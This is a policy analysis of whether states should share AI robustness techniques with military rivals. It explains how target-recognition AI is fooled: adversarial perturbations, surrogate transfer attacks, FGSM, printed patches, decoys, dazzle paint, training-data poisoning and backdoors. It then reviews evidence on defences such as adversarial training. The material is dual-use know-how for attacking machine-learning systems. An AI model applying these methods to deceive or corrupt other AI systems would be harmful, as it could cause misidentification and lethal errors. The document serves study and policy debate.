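# Sharing AI robustness methods with a military rival, and what it costs one's own power to deceive that rival's AI

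## The question and the argument behind it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and identify targets in satellite images, radar returns and drone video, and they prepare ways to fool the AI that their enemies use for the same purpose. Computer scientists are developing techniques that make AI harder to fool. Since about 2019, security policy researchers have asked whether rival states should share these techniques, because unreliable military AI can cause accidents that neither side wants. But if a state shares them, the deceptions it planned to use in a war may stop working.

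A state may keep some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and move them around so that no enemy can count on destroying them all in a surprise attack. If it expects a rival to search for the trucks by satellite and sort the images with AI, it might build dummy launchers to park where satellites will find them in a crisis. The rival's software would count them as real, and the rival would face more targets than it has missiles for. Russian troops in Ukraine already do something similar on a small scale against human drone operators, placing dummy weapons in plain view near much better hidden equipment, according to Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026).

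Now officials from the rival state come to talks on AI safety and ask for help training target-recognition AI that resists deception. They have a decent reason. AI that a chance pattern of light can mislead might report an attack that nobody has launched, which would endanger both countries. If the owner of the dummies helps, that danger shrinks, but its expensive dummies may become useless. The state that hands over the knowledge is the sharer, and the rival that receives it is the recipient.

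### How a machine learns to recognise a target

*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin software system, traces automatic target recognition to the detection of enemy aircraft in radar data during the Second World War. Engineers later extended it to optical and infrared images taken from aircraft and satellites. Newer systems, including GATR, use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples to tell objects apart.

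Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe how engineers train a neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which turns several input numbers into one output number. A weight sets how much each input counts, and the weights start out random. Engineers put in a labeled image, say of a truck, and compare the network's answer with the label. Backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The software repeats this process many times. Training AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, takes 90 passes through 1.28 million images, which takes less than two hours on modern graphics chips and would have taken at least six days on earlier hardware. The same procedure works on anything that engineers can write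 as numbers and label, such as a radar echo or a heat pattern.

A launcher-hunting network would have to pick out the few vehicles that carry nuclear missiles from pictures of launcher-like vehicles across a wide area. The US military has begun research on this kind of search, with North Korea among the countries of interest. But Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, in an argument summarised by the online magazine War on the Rocks, point out that few images of mobile nuclear launchers exist to train the network, which would have to tell the launchers from commercial trucks.

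### Why an enemy can fool it

The network learns to recognize a launcher from whatever regularities separate one set of labelled pictures from another, and some of these have little to do with the launcher. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment that shows the result. A target-recognition program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. For a commander in a crisis, that overconfidence may be more dangerous than the low accuracy.

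That program failed without any enemy interference because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An introductory brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the simpler example of a classifier that was trained only on cats and dogs and so cannot identify a fish. War constantly causes distribution shift through smoke, damage, new equipment and unfamiliar ground.

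An enemy can also cause the failure on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often small, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Whereas training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on an image, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error. If *f* is the trained network and *x* is an image that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change *d* such that *f*(*x* + *d*) gives a wrong label. The computer scientist Aleksander Madry gives the example of a picture that a network labels "airplane" with 91% confidence. When a pattern of calculated noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the picture, the network labels it "radiator" with 99% confidence.

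That example exists only inside a computer, but researchers have also altered physical stop signs so that the vision systems of automated cars misread them. An attacker may not need access to the target network. Fetter and Sankaran describe how an attacker can build a substitute that performs the same task (a surrogate model), develop a perturbation that fools it, and then use that perturbation on the original. This can work because networks that different teams built independently often make the same mistakes.

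Most military deception is cruder. A decoy is a false target that looks like a real one or gives off a similar signal. Finabel (2025), a European body that works on cooperation between armies, lists inflatable armoured vehicles, dummy artillery and fake radars on land, drones that imitate the electromagnetic signature of attack helicopters, and dummy submarines at sea. A decoy only has to match what the enemy's sensor measures. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes the foam and plywood drones that Russia sends towards Ukraine among its armed ones. They look unimpressive up close, but each carries a lens that returns a radar echo much like an armed drone's. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification as well as the enemy commander. He presents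 the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals so that it gives a false reading. A drone that navigates by satellite, for example, will fly to the wrong place if a stronger false signal gives it the wrong position. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reports Lithuania's account of how Moscow steers Ukrainian drones onto allied soil, which her article classifies as spoofing.

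Counter-AI options are the means a state holds ready to make an enemy's AI fail in war by deceiving, corrupting or overloading it. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's military trains for all three. Its troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to insert junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems, and to overload battlefield computers with noise. Western planners expect such attacks, and the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has studied how adversaries might counter AI-enabled capabilities and what that would mean for NATO.

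Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. A robustness method is a technique for training, testing or certifying a model so that it is harder to fool, and hardening means applying such methods to a particular system. A system may perform well in fog but poorly against an enemy who has studied it, or the reverse, and much of the dispute over sharing is about which kind of robustness a given method improves. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), current systems remain vulnerable to deliberate attack, and some experts expect this to continue unless researchers make a focused effort to change it.

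### Where the worry comes from

Imbrie and Kania were the first to state the problem clearly, in a 2019 CSET policy brief on AI safety among the great powers. They wanted the United States, China and Russia to talk about the reliability of military AI because they feared that armed forces would rush untested systems into service, leading to accidents or miscalculation. Cooperation could reduce that risk, but it might also make machine learning more reliable and so let competitors field AI-enabled systems "more quickly and effectively". Imbrie and Kania left open how the two effects compare.

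They restated the trade-off in 2020 in *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* and added a precedent. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and offered to share them with its enemy. The two authors thought something comparable might work for AI, but conceded that the sharing could be one-sided or that a rival could exploit it.

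*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed, among other measures, that states publish how they test military AI. In its analysis, the main drawback is that if other countries learn to test well, adversaries will field more effective AI. A government would then have to judge whether it has more to fear from an adversary's AI that works or from one that fails. The question has since become practical. In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue completed a joint white paper on testing weapons that contain AI, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

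Owners may also use AI more if it is safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which also allow people to drive faster. American officials declined to give Pakistan permissive action links because they feared that a country with better control over its warheads would keep them at higher readiness. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish the risk that joint safety research advances AI everywhere from the risk that it improves a rival's strategic capabilities relative to one's own.

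That relative loss troubles the owner of the dummy launchers. The writing on cooperation is mostly about reliability in general, where a rival gains a little in everything it does with AI. But a state that shares its methods may have paid for a specific deception plan and built a war plan around it, and one lesson its scientists teach the rival might ruin it.

### The argument against sharing

Spelled out, the case for refusing the rival's request needs five premises.

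1. The sharer holds counter-AI options that work. The dummies must draw the rival's software in actual use, which is more than looking convincing to the officers who ordered them. Since the sharer can seldom experiment on the rival's own system, it will usually have to infer this from trials against surrogate models.

2. Robustness methods would defeat those options. The premise concerns a match between particular methods and particular deceptions. Training that protects a network against tiny changes in pixels might or might not help it against a full-sized plywood launcher.

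3. The rival would not soon get the methods by itself. What counts is the marginal gain, meaning what the recipient gets from the sharer beyond what it would soon have had anyway. RAND grants that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same things sooner or later, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

4. The options would otherwise last until a war. Every deception has a shelf life, the time it keeps working before the enemy adapts. Maurin expects that once a system has learned from confirmed examples of a fake, it will label that fake correctly. Adaptation can take effort even when nobody intended to deceive. In the 1991 Gulf War incoming missiles broke up in flight, the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, and engineers had to make eleven software changes before it worked. Fetter and Sankaran add that a nuclear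 war would leave no time for such repairs, so a deception that protects launchers may need to work only once, provided that it stays undiscovered until then.

5. The loss of the options outweighs what the sharer gains from a rival whose AI is harder to fool. The gain includes fewer false alarms, fewer accidents near the sharer's own forces, and perhaps goodwill that makes other agreements easier. Against it stands whatever the deception would have been worth in a war that may never come.

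The argument is only as good as its weakest premise. If the dummies would not have fooled anyone, or the method is already in a public textbook, the sharer gives up nothing by teaching it. Nor does anyone need to be certain of a premise to act on it. Let *V* be the value of an option to the sharer, and let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities of the premises about the option, the method, the rival's own progress and the wait for a war, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it hold. The expected loss from sharing is then

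*V* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

and the final premise says that this exceeds the expected gain. With an invented figure of 0.7 for each probability, the product is about 0.24. Someone who finds every step likely should therefore expect to lose about a quarter of the option's value. That is far less than the argument suggests at first hearing, but it is still a great deal if the option protects a nuclear deterrent. (The formula treats each premise as simply true or false. In practice a robustness method may blunt a deception without ending it, and the loss shrinks accordingly.)

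### Knowledge that only defends

Some robustness knowledge may be purely defensive, making the recipient's AI safer without helping it see through the sharer's deceptions. The argument would not apply to such knowledge, however valuable the dummies are and however slow the rival is to learn. CNAS suggests that a state describe how it organises its testing but withhold technical details that would help an adversary test better. RAND leans towards sharing knowledge on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, though it notes that even these could have the seatbelt effect.

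Technical methods are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A country might agree to share only what its rival needs to keep its early-warning network from reporting a missile launch that never happened. Both countries want that network to be accurate. But the engineers who learn the method may work near the team that uses AI to search for the first country's launchers. Whether the method is defensive depends on whether it also helps that team's network ignore decoys.

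## What counter-AI options an army has and how well they work

The case for refusing the rival's request assumes that the sharer has counter-AI options that work. Armies certainly have options, since soldiers built dummies and painted their equipment long before they had computers. It is harder to tell whether these fool AI. A dummy gun that draws fire may have fooled a radar, a piece of software, a tired operator, or all of them. Only the software matters for the question of sharing, because that is the part a robustness method improves.

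### Where an enemy can interfere

An AI system that searches for targets uses a sensor to pick up signals from objects on the ground and a model to interpret the measurements. The model's weights come from training data. An enemy can interfere with the object, the signal, the sensor, the model or the training data.

An army can alter the scene itself with paint, nets or decoys. It has to know roughly what the enemy's sensors measure but needs no access to the enemy's software.

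An army can interfere with the signal by spoofing or by jamming, which drowns the real signal in noise. Some Russian drones now carry rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots of the interceptors that chase them, according to Air Force Times.

Poisoning means slipping corrupted examples into training data before the enemy trains a model on it. In a backdoor attack, one form of poisoning, the examples teach the network to give a wrong answer whenever a particular mark appears in the picture. Without the mark the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal the problem.

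Crafted inputs, such as the noise pattern that made a model classify an airplane as a radiator, act on the model itself. The attacker usually needs a surrogate model to calculate the pattern, and then must either put the altered input in front of the enemy's sensor or break into the network that carries the sensor's data.

The classes overlap, since a tarpaulin printed with a calculated pattern and thrown over a truck is both camouflage and a crafted input. Still, paint, decoys and jamming can defeat human observers too, whereas poisoning and crafted inputs exploit the way neural networks learn and do not affect an analyst looking at the same picture.

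Whichever point the deceiver chooses, the aim is either to make the software miss something real, such as a hidden truck (a false negative), or to make it count something fake as real, such as the dummy launchers (a false positive).

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in unusual paint began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with either zebra-like stripes or leaf-like swirls over most surfaces, including the tyres. The Royal Navy did something similar from 1917, painting ships in clashing geometric shapes, known as dazzle, so that submarine officers would misjudge their range and heading. A person will notice a striped truck much sooner than a green one, so the Russian paint is presumably meant to fool AI rather than human observers.

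The white stripes Russia paints on its military trucks are probably meant to fool the software on Ukrainian drones that hunt supply vehicles far behind the front. One of these drones, the American-made Hornet, can pick out possible targets before an operator confirms them. Recognition software typically gives an object a score for each category it knows, and reports a truck only if the score for "truck" is high enough. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains that such models learn to recognise a type of vehicle by its colours and markings as well as its shape, and Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage. If white stripes cover that camouflage, the score may fall too low and the drone may fly on.

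Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution". The Russian army is deliberately causing distribution shift. The painters did not need to steal the drone's software or calculate their stripes against a surrogate model, which makes the method cheap but unreliable. Humphreys expects any one design to have a "brief shelf life" (Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). The Ukrainians would have to retrain their classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern.

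It is not clear that zebra paint has saved any Russian trucks. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that it would "not prevent us in any way" from burning them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). This is weak evidence, because UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Kolesnyk was speaking on army television, and the report doesn't compare painted and unpainted trucks. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, cites a Russian military blogger, who has less reason than a Ukrainian officer to belittle the idea. He also thinks it unlikely that the patterns affect the modern algorithms in attack drones, though he adds that only combat will show whether they do.

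Many drones also carry thermal cameras, which measure heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher interviewed for the same report, says that stripes do not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. But Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks how well the stripes work depends on the quality of the algorithms, on how the drone combines images from its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

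Russia had already tried covering the wings of parked bombers with old tyres, in 2023. Some missiles find a target by comparing a camera's view with a stored picture, and the tyres were supposed to prevent a match. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark is better evidence than anyone has offered for the trucks, since her job involved such models. But she was speaking of models in general, and her remark does not establish that any missile missed.

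### Foam drones

The figures for Russia's decoy drones are better because Ukraine's air force reports on each month's attacks. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 long-range drones in that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066, about 40%, were decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, puts the decoy share for the same month at 38%. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40% for large attacks, and Air Force Times gives about a third. Maurin, the decoy maker, cites press reports of 50%. That is higher than the other estimates, but Russia may be moving towards it, as Frontliner reports plans for about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026.

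A Gerbera, the most common decoy, costs $2,000 to $3,000 by Frontliner's estimate, against $50,000 to $70,000 for the armed Shahed it imitates. Maurin says only that the decoys cost less than $10,000. Western surface-to-air missiles cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and some cost millions. *Drone Saturation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes Russia's campaign as attrition. Russia has tolerated losing more than three-quarters of its drones to wear down the defence.

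If a $500,000 missile destroys a $2,500 decoy, the defender has spent 200 times as much as the attacker. To narrow this gap, the Ukrainians now build interceptor drones such as the Sting, which Maurin also prices at $2,500. If a Sting brings down a Gerbera decoy at the first attempt, the two sides have spent about the same, but the decoy has still occupied a crew that could have been chasing an armed drone.

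The decoys have not broken Ukraine's defence against drones either. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, calculates that Ukraine intercepted 90.1% of long-range drones in June 2026 and between 93% and 96% during the heaviest recent attacks. Ukraine was short of interceptor missiles by then, and on 6 July it stopped none of the ballistic missiles Russia fired. Decoys may have contributed to the shortage, but attacks this heavy might well have caused it anyway.

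This evidence concerns radars, missiles and money rather than AI. The lens inside a Gerbera sends back a real echo, which a radar operator would have to interpret even without AI. The high share of decoys shows that Russia finds them useful, but it is not evidence that they fool a neural network. Maurin, whose company Fog Defence sells decoys, suggests that a decoy might either create a false picture for an automated system or use up some of its capacity before the system rejects it. He calls both ideas hypotheses. He did see a deception work on people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might have taken, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers coming out of a bunker to check.

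### Chinese doctrine and the exercise at Zhurihe

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a more systematic plan. Singer and Graham describe a series in its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that in May 2025 divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and recommended attacking all three at once.

Attacks on data include most of what an army can do to the scene, the signal and the training set. Troops would feed in junk data and use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle pass for another, even imitating the other's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres to send the enemy's AI on fruitless searches or break the patterns it learned in training. Attacks on computing power target the hardware, with missiles and cyberattacks against data centres and with electromagnetic noise.

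Singer and Graham also recount a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force seemed to be destroying the Red Force's artillery. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander had spread decoy guns across the range, together with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had directed its fire at these decoys, and each shot gave away a Blue gun's position.

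A decoy can evidently do more than waste ammunition. But the exercise has the same weakness as the foam drones as evidence about AI, because Blue might have shot at the decoys without any AI. The account also comes from the Chinese commander who won this staged contest, and his opponents were other Chinese troops.

PLA officers seem to expect the same treatment from their enemies. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its training so that pilots had to tell them apart, and a 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Chinese companies sell equipment both for deceiving an enemy and for resisting deception. One advertises inflatable, full-size copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, while others sell generators of false target signals or software that tests how easily a model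 can be fooled. Singer and Graham note that the firms market the testing software as defence, but that users can also learn from it how to attack.

### Printed patterns on a Jeep

The PLA's list of techniques includes adversarial attacks on machine-learning models, about which academic researchers have published thousands of papers. In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether such attacks would work outside a laboratory. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they imagined an American force, Blue, that searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Blue collects far more material than people can study, so software sorts it and people review only what the software flags. The enemy, Red, tries to stay hidden.

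The team began on a computer, with a small network that classified 73% of the pictures correctly in CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny images of ten kinds of object. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which works out for every pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's error, and then shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*L*)

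*x* is the original image, *ε* is the size of the shift, and ∇*L* is the gradient, which describes how the error *L* changes with each pixel. An attacker with a perfect copy of the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and had to use a surrogate, still cut it to 18%. When the team blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different sensors, accuracy under attack was 20%, hardly better for Blue.

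This would help a state that cannot practise on its rival's system. But the attacker in this test could change every pixel of every image directly, which no one can do to a satellite's camera without breaking into the enemy's network, and an intruder with that access could do more damage in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the surrogate did so well partly because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which led both networks to learn much the same thing.

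For the physical test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property of desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They printed adversarial patches, which are colourful patterns computed to confuse three particular detection models, and fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the models. When the team added the patches to images on a computer, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches had some effect at around 100 feet, where the software detected one Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer make out the pattern and the patches had no effect.

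Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which aircraft and satellites watch, which rules it out for anything that moves. They add that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail in one video frame out of a hundred. At 30 frames per second, the software would correctly identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the patch's success in one frame is independent of its success in the others, which seems generous to the side doing the tracking. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

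A radar simulation gave a similar result. Corner reflectors are cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots in a radar image. Placing one on each vehicle cut the software's combined score for finding vehicles and naming them correctly from 57% to 32%, while scattering reflectors at random made no difference. Retraining the software on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The enemy can also use a cluster of bright spots to decide where to send a camera.

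Simple distortions can disrupt audio AI more than sophisticated attacks. Software that identified Mandarin speakers from recordings was right 82% of the time on average. A sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint for people to notice, cut this to 70%, while ordinary static cut it to 56% and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. The sophisticated attack also failed when played into a microphone and sent by radio. Zhang and colleagues think audio attacks are maturing, and mention one by other researchers, FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100% of the time over the air. But they caution that many audio attacks have limited military value, because researchers typically test them in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

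The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that an enemy usually has a simpler and better option. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspects that the original researchers had picked their best examples. The evidence on hiding is persuasive, although the team tried only a few models and the field has had four more years to improve. The team did not study decoys, because it lacked the time and resources and the sponsor preferred to leave them out. The study therefore suggests that the sharer's printed patterns are nearly worthless, but it provides no evidence on whether the sharer's dummy launchers would work.

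### Satellite images and corrupted data

Satellites are the sensor that matters most to the owner of the launchers. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) considers counter-AI threats to software that analyses satellite images. The research it cites includes printed patches against aerial detectors and backdoors in networks trained on satellite images. These are research demonstrations, and the patches face the same problem of scale that defeated RAND's. The paper also cites reports from November 2023 of electromagnetic interference over Crimea, which suggest that forces in a real war can disturb a satellite's signal. Such interference might be more useful than a patch because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, an emitter that tracks a radar satellite accurately enough can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image, misleading both analysts and software. This weakness comes from how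 the radar works, so it would exist without any AI.

Backdoors can involve tampering with training data, the kind of attack with the least public evidence. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison rivals' military training data. PLA researchers listed data pollution and backdoors among their own methods in 2024. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) gives a reason to expect more such attacks, since armed forces now rely on AI to analyse very large amounts of data. The US military has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find American bases.

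This is evidence of motive and opportunity, but it does not show that anyone has successfully poisoned a military system. A state that had done so would keep quiet, so the lack of public cases proves little either way. An army might also be able to corrupt a rival's training data without breaking into anything. If it parks dummy launchers in the open for years, the rival's analysts may label some of them as real and train the network on the mistake. But if the analysts recognize a few as dummies and label them correctly, the network will learn to tell the difference.

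### When a person checks the target

A person operates or supervises most of these systems. Every drone in Ukraine still needs at least one human operator, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), and a spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, says that a human always authorises the strike. The PLA also says that people keep the decision to kill. A deception that fools the software may therefore achieve nothing unless it also fools the person.

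How much a human check helps depends on whether the deceiver is hiding something or showing something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a striped truck escapes the software 60% of the time, and that people can watch only 5% of the raw video but never miss a truck in the part they watch. The truck then stays unseen 57% of the time (0.6 × 0.95). The human check achieves almost nothing because people seldom look at video the software hasn't flagged. Now suppose that a dummy truck fools the software 60% of the time, and that an analyst checks everything the software flags but is fooled by the dummy one time in five. The dummy then draws a strike 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). This difference between hiding and showing something false exists wherever people see only what the software has selected.

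This may explain how Humphreys and Kolesnyk can both be right about the trucks. Humphreys describes the effect on a classifier. But *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, reports that Ukrainian drones are "still flown by remote human operators", and an operator watching the video will see a striped truck at once. Newdick thinks the paint could help only while a drone is searching on its own and could be a liability otherwise, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and a drone could learn to hunt for it. The Hornet lets one operator supervise several drones. As that number grows, operators will watch less of each drone's video, and hiding from the software will become more useful.

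Dummies that fail to convince the analyst still take up the analyst's time. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false positives would overwhelm the people reviewing them, at least until the force had to ignore its AI. That would be a success for the deceiver. The analyst may also be a less reliable check than the arrangement assumes. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can become dependent on technology, and recommended exercises in which officers practise spotting and overruling a machine's bad advice. If the analyst in the example above had stopped questioning the software, the dummy would draw a strike nearly 60% of the time instead of 12%.

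A calculated pattern can make software report a launcher in an empty car park, but an analyst would see the mistake at a glance. A full-sized dummy on a real truck might fool the analyst too. The rival would have perhaps a few dozen suspected launchers to examine, and in peacetime its analysts could spend days on each, so the owner has to build dummies that convince people as well as software. In a crisis the launchers would move, new images would arrive every few hours, and the analysts might have only minutes for each. The rival would then rely mainly on its software, so the dummies' ability to fool the software would matter most.

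## Which deceptions robustness methods can defeat

If the dummy launchers fool the rival's present software, refusing to help protects them only when the methods the rival has asked for would expose them. Researchers developed most of these methods against crafted inputs, which work differently from a full-sized dummy on a truck. The methods include retraining a network on examples of the deception, training it against the worst small change a computer can find, taking a vote over many noisy copies of an image, and comparing the reports of several sensors. None of them is meant to detect poisoned training data, so a backdoor may survive them all.

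### Retraining on examples

To retrain a network, engineers collect pictures of the deceptive objects, label them correctly, continue training from the existing weights, and test the result on pictures they held back. Zhang and colleagues did this in their radar simulation and recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the corner reflectors. Paint takes more work because it keeps changing, and the Radionavigation Laboratory reports that the Ukrainians are continuously adapting to it.

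Training a network to recognize fakes also requires examples that someone knows are fake. In Ukraine, a crew that shoots down a drone can inspect the wreckage to see whether it was a decoy. But if a country keeps its dummy launchers under a roof until a crisis, its rival has no wreckage to inspect and may not have a single picture that it knows shows a dummy. The rival could build its own dummies and photograph them with its satellites, but the network would then learn the flaws in those dummies, and the other country's dummies may have different flaws.

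The rival would do better with a network that resists deceptions it has never seen. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this for adversarial patches on car roofs, using only 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street. The detection software gives each car a confidence between 0 and 1, and users normally count anything above 0.5 as a detection. An undefended model averaged 0.83 on cars without a patch and 0.14 on cars with one. Retraining on ordinary pictures of the street raised the average for unpatched cars to 0.96. Patched cars still scored only 0.36 when the attacker had designed the patch for the undefended model, and 0.14 when it was designed for the retrained one.

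Wang and colleagues then pasted a square of random pixels onto each car in the training pictures and blacked out everything that was not a car. The squares train the model to recognise cars with something odd on the roof, and the blacking-out stops it from relying on the surroundings. The blacking-out initially made the model detect cars that weren't there, so a final round of training mixed the original pictures back in. The finished model scored 0.92 on clean cars and 0.73 against a patch designed for the undefended model. It scored 0.62 against an adaptive attacker, who knew the defence and designed the patch around it. When the attacker tried other ways of calculating the patch, the best of them lowered the score to 0.48, just under the threshold. With printed patches on real cars the model scored 0.75, against 0.38 for ordinary retraining. But it did worse on blurred video of cars without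 patches, scoring 0.65 against 0.95 for the ordinary retrained model.

The model never saw an enemy patch in training, so a rival that learned this method would not need to capture the sharer's patterns first, which is the concern in premise 2. But the method protects against patches seen from a low camera, and RAND's flights over the Jeep suggest that patches hardly work from higher up, even against undefended software. Teaching the method would therefore take away almost none of the launcher owner's ability to deceive the rival, but rather more from an army that hides trucks from low-flying drones.

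Such an army might cover the whole vehicle instead. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing (2026)* describes software that changes a vehicle's appearance so that it blends into its surroundings and lowers a detector's confidence. The patterns also worked in the physical world and on detectors that the designers had no access to. The software treats the vehicle as a flat picture, so the patterns may be less reliable on a moving truck, whose shape changes with the viewing angle. Still, a model that has learned to ignore a square on the roof may be fooled by paint that covers the whole vehicle.

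### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a computer searches for the most damaging change to every training picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the problem as one of optimisation, which engineers now usually write like this:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. L is the network's error, E is the average over all training images, and δ is a change to the image. For each image, the computer first looks for the δ that makes the error as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. It then adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst errors as small as possible.

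In practice the computer only approximates the worst change. It shifts each pixel slightly in the harmful direction, as RAND's attack on CIFAR-10 did, and reduces any change that exceeds the limit. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, an unrelated paper with the same title, repeated this ten times for every image before training the network on the altered version. Each step was 2/255 of the brightness range, and the limit was 8/255, about 3%, which people hardly notice.

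Adversarial training with ten searches for each learning step takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training, so the AlexNet run that takes less than two hours would take most of a day. No government would give up an intelligence programme over the extra computing. Adversarially trained networks often have to be larger too, which matters on a drone or a satellite, but engineers can shrink them afterwards. Wickramasinghe and colleagues made one radar network 18 times smaller, and its accuracy under attack fell by about two percentage points.

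A bigger worry for the rival is that the finished network still makes many mistakes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a fixed set of four strong attacks. The photograph figures below are for the most robust network in each category, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The radar figures come from Wickramasinghe and colleagues, who used a weaker attack, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

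| Images | Limit on change per pixel | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| MSTAR radar images (10 kinds of ground vehicle) | 8/255 | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| FUSAR-Ship radar images (5 kinds of ship) | 8/255 | 54.5% | 42.4% |

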